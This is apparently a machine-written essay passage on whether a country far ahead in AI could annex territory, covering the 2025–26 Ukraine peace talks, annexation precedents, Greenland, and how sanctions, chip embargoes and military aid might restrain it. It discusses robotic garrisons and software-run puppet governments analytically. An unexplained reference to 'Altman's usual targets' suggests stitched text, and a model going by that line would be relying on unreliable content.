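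Putin has demanded all four regions up to what Russia calls its state border. On 25 November the American envoy Jared Kushner said the territorial question was at an impasse and that he wanted to settle post-war security first (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine–U.S.–Russia talks deadlocked over territory, Kushner says* (2026)). After meeting senators on 1 December, his colleague Steve Witkoff said difficult decisions remained for all sides. Senator Jeanne Shaheen wanted more pressure on Putin, and Senator Chris Van Hollen said the administration was holding back interceptors that Ukraine urgently needed (Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner brief the Senate on Russia–Ukraine peace talks* (2026)). The envoys met British, French and German officials later that week but gave no details of any agreement (Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner hold talks with the national security advisers of Britain* (2026)).

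RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that letting Russia keep land, particularly with international recognition, may tempt other powers into wars of conquest. The risk is real, but a would-be conqueror would also consider Russia's losses. Lifting sanctions would restore some trade and perhaps the frozen reserves, but several hundred thousand Russian soldiers are dead. A conqueror might hope to avoid such deaths by using machines in place of soldiers.

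### Talk of annexation elsewhere

The United States has sometimes accepted annexations. It recognised Israel's claim to the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020. The National Interest's *Territorial Sovereignty* cites the Golan Heights decision as a limit of the norm against annexation. Few other countries recognised Israel's claim, but Morocco has since won wide support for its plan to give Western Sahara autonomy under Moroccan rule. Other governments' refusal to recognise an annexation can therefore weaken after decades if the ruler stays and has something to offer them.

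In January 2026 President Trump pressed Denmark to give up Greenland and threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him. Several of them sent small groups of soldiers to the island, and the EU considered tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. Trump then ruled out using force and dropped the tariff threat after talks with NATO's secretary general. Nobody outside his government can say how much the European response influenced him. Greenland has about 57,000 inhabitants and is as thinly populated as Altman's usual targets. But it is also the world's largest island and has a Danish military command and an American base.

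When Israeli ministers talked of annexing the West Bank in 2025, the United Arab Emirates called annexation a red line, and Trump said he would not allow it. Annexation could have undermined Israel's hopes of extending its diplomatic agreements with Arab states.

African leaders have reacted to a broader revival of imperial language. In *This time around, the colonisers have AI*, Allison reports that South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, warned against "a new form of colonialism" after the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called on Europe to help renew Western civilisation. Allison argues that AI could do for new empires what guns did for old ones. His article is an opinion piece that does not distinguish technological dominance from control of territory, but it shows how readily other countries may connect the two. A government with a large AI lead could face suspicion abroad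 well before it annexed any territory.

### How much would restrain a country far ahead in AI

For a very rich country, even mild sanctions could cancel the economic gain from conquest. Suppose a country with an output of $20 trillion a year seizes a territory of 6 million people who produce $60 billion. If it extracts half of that and spends $5.6 billion on a robotic garrison, it gains about $24 billion, or 0.12 per cent of its own output. Sanctions that reduced its output by more than that would make the annexation a loss. A government might accept the loss if it wanted a strait or a rare mineral, or if it cared more about prestige than money.

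Automation would make some sanctions less painful. A country whose robots made most of its consumer goods would need fewer imports, so it would need fewer exports to pay for them and would rely less on foreign reserves like those Russia lost. Its customers might also depend on it too much to break off trade. In 2022 European countries kept buying Russian gas at very high prices, which helped Russia earn a record trade surplus. Foreign firms and governments that ran their offices on the country's AI might find it just as hard to stop using it, especially if the country could switch off the service first. But the country's AI companies would lose foreign revenue, and other governments could seize the data centres they had built abroad.

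Imported parts would be a bigger problem. In 2017 Russia defied sanctions by moving German gas turbines to new power stations in Crimea, because it could not make suitable ones. An automated economy would need many more chips, and no country yet makes all the machines and materials needed to produce the best ones. Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories are especially hard to replace.

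An embargo on chips could erase a country's lead in AI, though it would not stop the machines the country already had. Suppose the leader has 1 million AI chips, of which 200,000 wear out each year, and its rivals have 500,000 and increase their stock by 50 per cent a year. If the leader can't get new chips, it has 800,000 after one year and its rivals have 750,000. After two years it has 600,000 and they have 1,125,000. Stockpiles and smuggling would slow the decline, and a country with a complete chip industry of its own would escape it. Robots might build that industry faster, though they would still need the minerals.

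Military aid could remain the most damaging foreign response, as long as other countries could still supply effective weapons. If the occupier's AI could find every shipment or disable every foreign drone, rivals might have nothing useful to send. With a smaller lead in AI, the occupier would probably still be vulnerable to the kind of cheap weapons that have worn down Russian forces. A coalition is unlikely to drive out a nuclear power as one drove Iraq out of Kuwait, so outside help would make the occupation harder to sustain but might not end it.

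The leader could also avoid many of these penalties by not annexing territory. Fazal points out that the United States toppled the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but left their borders in place. Many governments opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, yet the Security Council soon acknowledged the Americans and British as occupying powers and lifted most of the old trade embargo. A country with a robotic garrison could similarly install a nominally independent government and use software to do most of that government's work. It would still need collaborators, but perhaps only enough to serve in a cabinet and represent the country at the United Nations.
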